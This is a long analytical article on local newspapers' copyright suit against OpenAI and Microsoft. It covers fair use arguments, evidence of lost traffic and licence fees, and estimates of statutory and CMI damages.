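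Both sides have hired economists to measure what happened to the plaintiffs' traffic, and OpenAI says its expert found no effect from ChatGPT. Kint objects that growth in a company's overall traffic proves nothing about particular articles, and that OpenAI has to disprove harm. The Second Circuit gave some support to that position in 2024, when it rejected the Internet Archive's defence for lending out digital copies of books. It put the burden on the Archive and was not persuaded by the Archive's experts, who had found no measurable loss of sales. However, the Archive was lending complete books to readers, which made it far easier to infer that the copies substituted for the originals.

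### Market effect: lost licence fees

A newspaper might also argue that the harm is the fee OpenAI should have paid for permission to train, but this reasoning is circular. Anyone who copies without a licence deprives the owner of a fee, so if losing that fee always counted as harm, this factor could never favour fair use.

The Second Circuit has dealt with the circularity by counting lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It set that limit in 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. Publishers already had a working system for selling permission to photocopy, so their lost fees counted. TVEyes lost partly on this ground too, because its paying customers showed that a market existed for searchable clips, and Fox was earning nothing from it.

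In 2006, however, the same court allowed a publisher to print small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band, although the publisher had first tried to buy a licence. Because the book used the posters in a transformative way, the court held that their owner could not claim the lost fee as market harm. The market harm factor therefore depends partly on the purpose factor. The poster case is the closer match if Judge Stein considers training highly transformative, while *Texaco* and *TVEyes* are closer if he considers it an ordinary commercial input.

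Other judges have disagreed in similar ways. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences, while Judge Bibas, in *Ross*, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data.

News organisations have better evidence of a licensing market than novelists had for their old books, because AI companies have been paying some news organisations for years. But the companies may be paying for more than permission to train. The government points out that publishers can sell them specialised access to current and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. The Richner publishers have a further problem, because nobody was offering small papers a deal. Their lawyer cites this as evidence of unfairness, but OpenAI could cite it as evidence that no market for their archives existed. The publishers would then have to argue that one was "likely to be developed"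 if OpenAI had asked first.

### Market effect: a flood of competing text

Under the newest theory, dilution, a model can damage the market for a newspaper's story without repeating it. It can produce so many other articles, so cheaply, that readers and advertising money spread across them, leaving too little for the newspaper.

The news plaintiffs calculate that OpenAI's technology could generate a million 500-word news-style articles for about $6,800. Their example is Prism News, which they say has four employees and runs 200 AI-generated publications, some posing as local newsrooms. Newspapers call such sites "pink slime". Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025) reported that the newspapers had asked the court to make OpenAI reveal how these outlets use its models.

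Judge Chhabria gave the theory its main judicial support in *Kadrey*. He accepted that courts normally compare one original work with one alleged copy, but thought a technology that lets a single person generate countless competing works needed a different approach because it could remove people's incentive to create the originals. The news plaintiffs cite his view that news may be more vulnerable to this competition than other kinds of writing. Judge Alsup had rejected the theory in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

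No court has yet ruled against an AI company because of dilution. The objection in principle is that copyright protects a work from copying, not from competition. If a second newspaper opened in the town and sent its own reporters to cover the school board, the older paper could lose half its readers without any infringement. By the same reasoning, an AI model could also draw readers away without infringing, unless the copying used to build it makes a difference.

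It is also hard to prove that copying the publishers' articles caused the market harm. Their sites supplied about 0.08% of the text in C4, a public dataset of web text, and a model trained without their articles would write pink slime (low-quality content posing as local news) just as well. The Supreme Court's test for market harm helps the publishers because it considers the effect if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which would include copying from every other newspaper. It is still unclear how much a model's ability to write news depends on news articles rather than on the rest of its training data.

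A model cannot report a local vote that nobody attended. A pink slime site that covers a library closure has to get the facts from somewhere, probably the local paper. Such a site competes with the paper more directly than most competitors do, but the complaint is then again about the use of facts, which copyright does not protect.

Plaintiffs in the consolidated litigation now have less evidence of dilution. They had submitted a paper on the subject by the researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty and an expert report based on it. Judge Stein struck both after the plaintiffs chose not to oppose OpenAI's request, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. He therefore did not decide whether the theory is sound.

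### The Justice Department against the Copyright Office

The U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI on 1 September 2026, three days before the motions. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training language models on text is fair use. The government is not a party to the case, and Judge Stein doesn't have to agree.

Their main argument is that training and outputs are separate uses. They say training copies a work to teach a model and reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot substitute for the work. If ChatGPT later repeats an article, a court can judge that answer separately. They consider possible future outputs "simply not relevant" to training. This goes further than *Google Books*, where the court considered what the public would see, although it also treated search, snippets and downloads by libraries as distinct uses.

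The government rejects Judge Chhabria's dilution theory outright. Its lawyers note that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and they argue that by the judge's reasoning she would have owed Hemingway money for every book she published. But the theory depends on scale, and Didion could write only one book at a time. Judge Chhabria had also specifically rejected the comparison between a model and a human learner.

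They also rely on *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that allowed Google to copy thousands of lines of Oracle's code into its Android phone software. The Court counted the public benefit of new programs when it assessed market effect, which helps OpenAI because its models have obvious benefits. But the Court also stressed that the code was functional and far from the core of what copyright protects, and a newspaper feature is hard to describe that way.

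In part of its statement, the government argues on policy grounds that licensing fees would leave only the largest technology companies able to build models, and would mainly subsidise "old mainstream media companies" because they have published so much. It says independent publications gain more from cheap access to AI. That argument is hard to apply to the Rye Record, which has three employees. Richner Communications and the other publishers are asking for the payments that the government says would favour their larger rivals.

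The news plaintiffs told Judge Stein to give the government's opinion "little weight", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Kint says the government is unfairly trying to influence the outcome, and cites criticism from Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the Trump movement, who wants the Justice Department to withdraw the statement. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported that the start-up Ross had also pointed the Third Circuit to the statement in support of its pending appeal, but Ross lost the appeal.

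The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, took a different view from the Justice Department in a May 2025 report on AI training. The Office accepted that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but concluded that some commercial uses go beyond fair use, especially when a company trains on works to produce competing content. It took dilution and lost licence fees seriously. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the Justice Department wants a simpler rule, under which courts would not treat training as infringement unless a separate use substitutes for the protected text.

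The Trump administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, the day after the report appeared, and she was still challenging her removal in September 2026. The Justice Department calls the report's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and says courts owe it no deference. Judge Stein can indeed decide the law for himself, and he need not defer to the Justice Department's statement either.

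### About fifty outside briefs

Dozens of people and organisations outside the case applied to file briefs as amici curiae, or friends of the court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World first counted 52 proposed briefs and later collected 51, all of which needed Judge Stein's permission. Libraries and legal scholars are among those supporting fair use. Libraries have their own interest because the rules that allowed Google to scan books also protect text searches and other research on digital collections.

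The blog's author, the law professor Edward Lee, submitted one of the briefs, and the Justice Department quotes an article by him against the dilution theory. He is therefore not a detached observer on that point, though the blog reports filings from both sides.

Academics who support fair use give different reasons. Sag, a copyright scholar, notes that the government reached its conclusion by separating training from a model's later output. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues from history. University researchers discovered that models improve when they train on larger and more varied data, and the article recommends that courts ask whether training had a fair use purpose at universities before they judge the companies that adopted the practice. A newspaper could answer that university research and a product that earns billions of dollars are different uses,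 which is the kind of distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Warhol*.

Other judges are receiving similar arguments. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a case in San Francisco, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) supports the developers' request for judgment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is a digital rights group, and Chamber of Progress is a technology industry association. The court had set a hearing for 30 October.

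### Why retrieval could come out differently

A judge could rule that training is fair use but that some or all retrieval is not. Suppose a local paper publishes the only report on a school board vote, and a resident asks ChatGPT about the vote a few hours later. ChatGPT fetches that article and uses it to tell the resident the same news. This is much closer to the newspaper's own purpose than using the article as one part in 500 million of a training set.

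OpenAI says its web-browsing service is a research tool, not a newspaper, and takes facts from pages. It compares the service's copying to that in *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which Accolade copied Sega's game code to find out how to make its own games work on Sega's console. An appeals court in California allowed the copying because Accolade needed it to reach information that copyright did not cover, and its finished games did not include Sega's code. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT likewise has to copy a page briefly to extract a fact, such as a 5–2 vote.

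That argument is weak if the answer closely follows the reporter's story. In the news publishers' suit against Cohere, according to Loeb & Loeb, the judge considered the original elements of the publishers' presentation of the facts, which a close paraphrase can copy.

The New York precedents also offer less support for retrieval. Besides *TVEyes*, they include *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, in which a trial judge in the same Manhattan court ruled in 2013 against a service that scanned news websites and sent paying subscribers short excerpts. Meltwater called itself a search engine, but the judge found that it substituted for the news it copied. OpenAI could point out that its users receive newly written answers with links, while Meltwater's received the publishers' own sentences. The Copyright Office thought retrieval less likely than training to be transformative, particularly when a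 product summarises news articles instead of linking to them.

Market harm is also easier to imagine with current news, because people are still reading a story on the day it is published and OpenAI cannot call it old news. AI companies pay for access to current reporting, so the argument that newspapers lose licence fees is harder to dismiss as circular. But visits lost to answers that give only the facts would still not count as market harm.

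Microsoft describes Copilot as letting people have a "conversation with the internet about what it knows". Kint replies that it is journalists who know things, not the internet. In their September motion, the news plaintiffs sought a ruling on retrieval against Microsoft alone, but Judge Stein gave them until 25 November to extend the request to OpenAI.

As a fallback, OpenAI argues that websites gave implied permission for retrieval by failing to block its browsing agent. Times employees discussed the agent nine days after OpenAI announced it, but the paper took nearly a year to act. The *Meltwater* judge rejected a similar argument, partly because robots.txt did not seem to specify which uses a publisher allowed. OpenAI responds that Meltwater offered no expert evidence on this point, and that publishers can refuse one use and permit another because OpenAI's agents have separate names.

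A large newspaper with a technical staff may struggle to explain a year's delay, but a weekly with six employees may never have heard of the agent. If it hadn't, its silence is weak evidence of consent.

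## Whether chatbots cost local papers readers and licence fees

Richner Communications and the other publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft have "robbed" them of advertising, subscription and licensing income. If a resident asks ChatGPT whether the town library is closing and never visits the newspaper's website, the paper loses the advertising money from that visit and a chance to sell a subscription. It also gets no licence fee for the article behind the answer. The publishers expect slower damage too, because advertisers and licensees may lose interest in a paper with fewer readers, and a paper with less income struggles to keep its journalists.

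The publishers give no figure for lost visits, subscribers or revenue at any of the 35 companies. The only traffic figures they give are for the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, with over 700,000 users a month, and its parent WEHCO, with over 2.3 million. With only one count for each, these figures can't show a decline. The publishers don't have to prove the loss in a complaint, but they will need such evidence later. For now the best evidence comes from surveys and from traffic studies of other websites.

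### How many people get news from chatbots

Chatbots are still a minor source of news, and surveys disagree about whether their use is growing in the United States. Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Most of the growth was in Asia, Africa, Latin America and parts of Europe, and Press Gazette reported that the same data showed no rise in Britain or the US.

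Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) does show a rise. In Pew's August 2026 survey of 5,166 American adults, 15% said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. "Sometimes" is a looser standard than "weekly", and Pew's survey is more recent, so both results could be right. Only 3% of Pew's respondents said "often", and 65% said "never". More people got news at least sometimes from search engines (70%), news websites or apps (66%) and social media (59%).

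In the Reuters Institute survey, 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. It's unclear whether this helps or hurts newspapers. The most common use was asking a follow-up question, which someone might do after reading the article. But intensive news consumers are also the most likely to pay for a subscription, so losing even a few would noticeably reduce a paper's revenue.

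Both surveys asked about news in general. A resident might ask ChatGPT to explain a war and still rely on the local paper, or a neighbour, for news about the school board.

### How often anyone clicks through

The Reuters Institute also asked how often people click through to the original source. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often did so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Most of that gap exists because so few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of the sample did, which means close to half of those users said they always or often click through.

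According to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*, the tracking company TollBit found that the click-through rate from AI tools fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. AI tools supplied 0.12% of the visits publishers received through links on other sites or services, while Google supplied about 80%. At that rate, if all 700,000 of the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's monthly users had arrived through such links, about 840 would have come from an AI tool.

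TollBit has an interest in this subject because it is a licensing platform as well as an analytics company, as News/Media Alliance's *New Report Shows AI Chat Bots Provide Virtually No Referral Traffic* mentions. But a leaked OpenAI file also suggests that chatbots send little traffic to publishers. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* reported that, for one of the best-performing pages in the file, ChatGPT had displayed links 610,775 times and users had clicked 4,238 times, or 0.69%.

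OpenAI and Microsoft can point to a 17% rise in click-throughs from ChatGPT to websites between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to figures from the bot-detection company DataDome in Digiday's *AI visibility is no longer about referral traffic* (2026). But DataDome's network covers more than 400 companies of all kinds, and a 17% rise from such a low base brings a local paper very few readers.

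None of this measures lost visits directly. If someone asks ChatGPT about the library and doesn't click through, the data look the same whether that person used to check the local paper's website every day or would never have opened it. In the second case, the paper has lost nothing.

### Google's part in the decline

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports figures from Chartbeat, an analytics company with thousands of client websites worldwide. Over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60% for small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for those with more than 100,000 daily page views. Chartbeat sorted the sites by traffic, so its small publishers include many that aren't local newspapers, but a weekly like the Mountain Home News would probably be in that group or below it.

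Total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal for a year with fewer elections. Readers arriving directly, or through email and apps, made up for part of the loss. Small sites contribute few of these page views, so their traffic could have fallen much more without much effect on the total.

The newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, but most search traffic comes from Google. Since May 2024, Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Like chatbot answers, these summaries can reduce visits to a newspaper's site, but the newspaper would be unlikely to recover that loss from OpenAI.

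The cleanest estimate of the effect of Google's AI Overviews concerns Wikipedia. Google introduced these summaries at different times in different places, and *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used this to compare English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. It found that AI Overviews had reduced monthly search traffic to the English versions by about 5%. If newspapers lost a similar share, the summaries would explain only a small part of the falls that Chartbeat measured. The effect on news could be smaller still, because Google turns the summaries off for some searches about breaking stories. The trend may also have changed. *Search Engine Land and Other Search Pubs Cite Seer's 2026 CTR AIO* (2026), from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that click rates on results with AI Overviews rebounded by 85% in the first two months of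 2026.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tracked daily visits to 30 newspaper websites and used a statistical method to find points where average traffic shifted. They found a drop in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Direct visits fell moderately before May 2024, while visits from search held steady. Both fell after Google introduced AI Overviews and then changed its ranking system that August.

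The timing of the 2023 drop doesn't fit very well with ChatGPT as the cause. ChatGPT could not browse the web until that spring, so it was useless for current news when the decline began. The papers were also very large. The median site had about 3.6 million visits a day, several times the number of users the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette gets in a month.

ChatGPT could still be responsible for some of the lost search traffic. When a person asks ChatGPT a question instead of Google, the only effect on referral data is a missing visit from Google. Zhao and Berman cite research showing that people who take up chatbots search less and visit fewer smaller websites. This is probably the best support for the publishers' theory, although it covers websites in general rather than news sites specifically. None of these studies measures Copilot separately.

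### Whether blocking chatbots brings readers back

Zhao and Berman found that publishers lost visitors after blocking AI crawlers, the opposite of what would be expected if chatbots drew readers away by using publishers' articles. About three-quarters of the top publishers in their study had asked AI crawlers to stay away, starting in mid-2023. Zhao and Berman compared publishers that had just done so with others that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. A panel that records the browsing of American households showed a similar fall, though less precisely, so the lost visits were probably not just from bots.

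Zhao and Berman think papers that blocked chatbots lost visits mainly because the chatbots stopped mentioning them, so fewer people thought of visiting. OpenAI could use this as evidence that being in ChatGPT is good for a newspaper. However, the effect is surprisingly fast, given that in 2023 ChatGPT got most of its answers from training, which blocking a crawler does not undo. Publishers with traffic problems may also have been quicker to block. The estimates for smaller publishers were also negative, but too imprecise to conclude much from.

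Even if exposure in chatbot answers helps, local papers may get less of it. Digiday reported that the web design company Webflow examined 2,000 websites and found that AI answers mentioned large companies twice as often.

The publishers could test the effect on readership themselves. CherryRoad could block OpenAI's retrieval agent at a randomly chosen half of its outlets and compare visits and subscriptions after six months. It would have to enforce the block on its servers, not just in robots.txt. The test would not measure any harm from articles already used to train the models, but it would be much better evidence about the effect of retrieval than anything now public.

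### Who gets paid for news

OpenAI and Microsoft pay for some journalism, mostly from large companies. The Current notes that News Corp and Axel Springer have AI licensing deals. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that its parent's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. Such deals cover current articles and their display in ChatGPT as well as training, so it is hard to infer the value of an old archive from the price.

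Licensing deals also don't guarantee visitors. TollBit found that the click-through rate for sites with deals fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth. That was still about five times the general rate, perhaps because the companies with deals tend to be well known.

OpenAI and Microsoft have given local newsrooms some money, but as grants rather than licence fees. In October 2024, they promised up to $10 million in cash and software credits, through the nonprofit Lenfest Institute, to help metropolitan news organisations experiment with AI. Newsday and The Seattle Times, which were among the first five recipients, have since sued OpenAI.

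Small papers may be more likely to sell licences through a marketplace than by negotiating their own contracts. In February 2026 Microsoft announced the Publisher Content Marketplace, in which publishers set their terms and are paid according to how much AI products use their content. Microsoft developed the idea with large publishers such as Condé Nast and Hearst, but said that small ones could take part. There seem to be no public figures for what a local weekly earns from it. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) mentions another option, "pay per crawl", which lets a website charge an AI company each time the company's crawler requests a page.

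The RSL Collective, which started in September 2025, is the closest thing publishers have to a union. It is free to join and aims to negotiate for all its members together, much as music societies do for songwriters. Radio stations pay those societies because playing songs without permission is clearly illegal. AI companies say they don't need permission to train their models, and none of the largest had agreed to pay the collective when it launched. A court victory for any publisher would make schemes like this far more useful.

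A newspaper will also find it hard to charge for its articles if it can't or doesn't keep crawlers out. TollBit found that 42% of the page requests by ChatGPT's retrieval agent in late 2025 were to sites that disallowed it in robots.txt. OpenAI's promise to obey robots.txt is about its training crawler, whereas this agent fetches pages for users. The websites are partly at fault too. In tests by the data company HasData, almost 40% of the sites that had banned OpenAI's training crawler sent it a page anyway, according to Digiday.

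### What the publishers' text might earn

In its reply to The New York Times in January 2024, OpenAI wrote that no single source of data, including the Times, mattered much to what a model learns. That is surely true of the Mountain Home News, and probably of all the publishers together, since their websites supplied only about 0.08% of the C4 dataset.

But OpenAI has also said that it could not build leading models without copyrighted works. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI could replace any one newspaper but not the whole body of published writing. If it paid each owner only according to how much worse the model would be without that owner's text, nearly every owner would get nothing. This is the economic argument for collective licensing, which would benefit small papers most.

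AI companies don't publish a price per token for news, so any estimate of what the publishers' text is worth has to be based on the price of something else, such as books. In late 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company, identified by Bloomberg as Microsoft, would pay $5,000 to train on a book for three years. A 75,000-word book has about 100,000 tokens, so the price was about five cents a token.

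Another way to estimate licence fees is to suppose that OpenAI put 1% of its revenue into a fund and divided it among all the owners of text in a dataset like C4, according to their share of the tokens. The publishers put OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month. The 1% is an invented figure that can easily be scaled up or down.

| Publisher | Tokens in C4 | Three years at the book price | Three years from a 1% fund |
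|---|---|---|---|
| The Ogden Newspapers | 71.0 million | $3.6 million | $330,000 |
| CherryRoad Media | 15.9 million | $790,000 | $73,000 |
| Richner Communications | 3.0 million | $150,000 | $14,000 |
| Rye Media Partners | 118,855 | $5,900 | $550 |
| Rust Publishing ID (Mountain Home News) | 75,875 | $3,800 | $350 |
| The New Mexican | 334 | $17 | $1.50 |
| All 33 publishers found in C4 | 129.2 million | $6.5 million | $600,000 |

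The book price is probably too high for news. It comes to about $21 for a C4 page of average length, and few buyers would pay that for a seven-year-old notice about road repairs. But C4 holds only what one crawl collected, and the New Mexican has published since 1849, so its full archive must be worth more than $17.

Even so, the amounts are small for most papers. At the book price, the Mountain Home News would get about $1,300 a year, which wouldn't pay a reporter for a month. Licensing old articles for training might be fair to local publishers, but it is unlikely to rescue them.

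### Whether a chatbot can do without the local paper

New reporting gives a local paper more bargaining power than its archive does, because a model's training data cannot include a vote held last night. As of January 2026, ChatGPT's training data ended in June 2024, according to analysts at the marketing software company Semrush. MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* reported their finding that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024, and answered the rest without consulting any website.

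Researchers who test chatbots on local knowledge also depend on newspapers. *LocalBench* (2025), a set of questions about American counties, used a language model to read local news articles and write questions with a single correct answer, such as which programme was paused in March 2024. If no one had reported the pause, the question could not have been written, and there would probably be no page where a chatbot could find the answer.

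Chatbots also get such questions wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reproduces twelve wrong answers to multiple-choice news questions, seven of them from its US and Canadian set. It also reproduces another wrong answer, in which the chatbot accepted a false claim built into the question. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often chatbots make such mistakes. If ChatGPT gives a resident the wrong closing date for the library, the resident may go back to the newspaper, but only if they notice the mistake.

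Chatbots can sometimes draw on sources other than the local paper. Many school boards post their agendas and minutes online, and some also post videos of their meetings. A chatbot could use the minutes to report that the board voted 5–2 to close the library, though perhaps a few weeks late. With a video, it could report the vote before a weekly newspaper did. Its answer would not include what the librarian said in the car park afterwards, or that the promised saving of $300,000 left out the cost of breaking the lease, unless a reporter had found out. But a resident who only wanted the result of the vote might no longer need the paper, which would then lose that reader even though nobody had copied its work.

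## What the newspapers could win

The publishers want damages, legal costs, a permanent injunction against further infringement, and an order removing registered works from OpenAI's models and training data. They don't specify a total amount. Nine other newspapers that sued the same companies in November 2025 asked for more than $10 billion, according to the news site Infrastructure Brief. The Richner publishers could receive anywhere from nothing to billions of dollars, depending largely on what a court counts as one work or one violation.

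### Damages for infringement

The five registered publishers can choose between two kinds of damages at any time before final judgment. The rules are in section 504 of the Copyright Act, which appears in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*:

- Actual damages cover the owner's losses, plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement that those losses do not already account for.
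- Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to think it was infringing.

The publishers do not say how many registered works the five own. For 1,000 articles, for example, statutory damages would be between $750,000 and $30 million, or up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful.

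An infringer owes a single amount for each work, however many times it infringed that work, according to Congress's explanation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. If OpenAI trained GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same story, the newspaper would get one award for it. OpenAI and Microsoft would owe that award together if they were jointly liable, but might each owe one if they had infringed separately.

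Either side can insist that a jury set the amount of statutory damages, according to the Ninth Circuit's guide to instructing juries, *Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*. The publishers have already asked for a jury trial. Samuelson and Wheatland, two copyright scholars, note that the law gives hardly any guidance beyond telling courts to award what they consider just. The judge who first reviewed Anthropic's settlement with book authors said the most common award is the minimum, $750 per work. That makes $750,000 a more realistic starting point for 1,000 articles than $30 million.

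### One award per article or per issue

The total falls sharply if a court counts newspaper issues instead of articles. Under section 504, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. If the 1,000 articles came from 40 issues, the range would be $30,000 to $1.2 million, or up to $6 million for wilful infringement.

The leading New York precedent is *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc* (Wood, 2010), in which two companies had copied and sold two albums of ten songs each without permission. The Second Circuit upheld one award per album from each company, or four in all, instead of one per song. The law firm Proskauer reports that the damages came to only $2,400.

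The same court had earlier ruled the other way for 13 songs that a defendant put on seven CDs. IP In Brief, a legal blog, explains that the owner had issued those songs separately, so each qualified for its own award. The number of awards in New York therefore depends on how the owner published the works.

Newspapers sell a printed issue as a bundle, but they also give each article its own web page. The closest case is *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2011), which dealt with recordings that music companies sold both on albums and as single tracks. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed a separate award for each recording that the companies had issued individually. That favours the five publishers, who say they routinely post their print articles online.

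OpenAI could reply that a news website is a compilation too. The US Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024) treats such a site as a "collective work", which is a type of compilation. The Copyright Alliance (2024), an ally of publishers, told the Office that owners should be able to recover for individual articles that have independent economic value. Some other federal appeals courts use that test, but the Second Circuit declined to adopt it in the album case.

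### If registration came too late

A publisher that registered an article too late cannot get statutory damages or its lawyers' fees. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group, considers copyright suits viable for publishers only with statutory damages, because litigation is expensive.

Actual damages would be tiny by comparison. At five cents a token, roughly what one AI company offered for books, a 600-token article would be worth $30 and 1,000 articles would be worth $30,000.

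The rules on profits look more favorable to the newspapers. A newspaper has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources. But the Second Circuit ruled in 2001 that the revenue must be reasonably related to the infringement, so the newspapers cannot rely on OpenAI's total revenue of $2 billion a month. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens earned all of that revenue, and the revenue were divided equally among the tokens, 1,000 articles would account for about $1,400 a year before expenses. The newspapers may be unable to recover any profits if OpenAI has none.

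### Damages for removing copyright information

All 35 publishers can seek damages for the removal of copyright management information (CMI). Under the US Code's *Civil remedies*, they can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, even if they registered their copyrights late. That minimum is more than three times the usual minimum for infringement. If OpenAI removed CMI from 100,000 articles and each counted as one violation, the damages would range from $250 million, which is less than four days of OpenAI's revenue, to $2.5 billion.

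Congress did not specify how to count violations. OpenAI could argue that running a script over a whole dataset was one act, which would reduce the damages to between $2,500 and $25,000. In 2007, a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted a similar argument from the Associated Press, which had sent a photograph to more than a thousand subscribers. The judge thought this should count as one violation because it was one act of distribution. But that case involved one photograph, while OpenAI allegedly removed titles and bylines from many articles. The publishers could also argue for more than one violation per article if OpenAI removed an article's title and byline again for a later dataset.

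| Example | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 registered articles, counted separately | $750,000 | $30 million | $150 million |
| The same articles, counted as 40 issues | $30,000 | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| The same articles, registered too late | No statutory damages | No statutory damages | No statutory damages |
| 100,000 stripped articles, one violation each | $250 million | $2.5 billion | No higher rate |
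| 100,000 stripped articles, one violation in all | $2,500 | $25,000 | No higher rate |
| The CMI claim fails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A judge can reduce or cancel CMI damages if the violator had no reason to know it was breaking the law. This is unlikely to help OpenAI much, because the publishers cannot win the claim without disproving that excuse.

### How the five and the other thirty would fare

If the CMI claim fails, the thirty publishers without infringement claims get nothing, while the other five can still seek damages for infringement. If it succeeds, most of the money could go to the thirty. Suppose the 100,000 stripped articles were divided among the publishers in proportion to their text in the C4 dataset. At $2,500 an article, the awards would be:

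- about $137 million for Ogden, with 55,000 articles
- about $15 million for the five registered publishers together, with 5,900
- about $147,000 for the Mountain Home News, with 59.

The Idaho paper's award would be about twice its estimated yearly income from subscriptions. These amounts are before lawyers' fees, and the publishers could agree to split the money differently.

The five might collect both kinds of damages for the same article. In 2013, a jury in the same Manhattan court awarded the photographer Daniel Morel the maximum of $1.2 million for the wilful infringement of eight pictures of the Haiti earthquake, plus $20,000 for CMI violations. The infringement award came to $150,000 per picture, so a jury can go far above the usual $750.

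The judge may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, so the publishers could owe money if they lose. Under a 2016 Supreme Court decision, judges give substantial weight to whether the loser's position was reasonable. Such an order seems unlikely here because several judges have allowed similar claims against OpenAI to proceed, but the possibility would still be frightening for a newspaper with three employees.

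### Whether the infringement was wilful

In New York, infringement is wilful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. According to Samuelson and Wheatland, Congress meant the higher damages for exceptional cases, but courts often apply them to people who didn't know they were infringing but should have.

Richner Communications and the other publishers call wilfulness "beyond dispute". Their main evidence is the line about needing copyrighted materials, which comes from OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) to a House of Lords committee, dated 5 December 2023. The line is not from testimony by Sam Altman, whom the document does not name.

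The committee had asked for OpenAI's position on copyrighted training data and whether it could build models without any. OpenAI replied that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, photographs, forum posts and scraps of code, so it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs. It also said it believed that "legally copyright law does not forbid training".

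In context, the line is poor evidence of wilfulness. OpenAI acknowledged using copyrighted works but expressly denied that this was illegal. Copyrighted works can also be licensed, and OpenAI listed material licensed from other companies as one of its three main sources of training data and mentioned its deal with the Associated Press. The passage does show that OpenAI had considered the copyright question by December 2023, so it could hardly claim ignorance about models it trained later.

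The publishers' web pages also carried copyright notices and links to terms of use, and OpenAI and Microsoft kept training and selling models after other copyright owners sued in 2023. The publishers cite a reported clash between Altman and Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, about a paper she co-wrote that mentioned criticism of the company over copyright. This evidence suggests the companies knew that copyright owners objected, but it does not prove that the companies thought the owners were right.

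A reasonable belief in fair use is a good defence against a claim of wilfulness, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. OpenAI can point to the two California rulings of June 2025 that training was fair use, and to the Justice Department's support. Both came too late to show what it believed when it built GPT-3, though it could cite the *Google Books* decision for that period. To prove its belief was sincere, OpenAI might have to reveal legal advice it would rather keep private. Internal messages showing that staff expected to lose in court, or had deliberately collected articles from behind paywalls, would be much stronger evidence for the newspapers than the line from the House of Lords.

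The accusation is even weaker against Microsoft. The publishers say it is "joined at the hip" with OpenAI, but they need evidence of what Microsoft itself knew.

### The Anthropic settlement

The obvious comparison is the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay book authors and publishers. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on 20 July in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). It covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. The judge also cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). That leaves roughly $2,900 a work before other expenses, and authors often have to share this money with their publishers.

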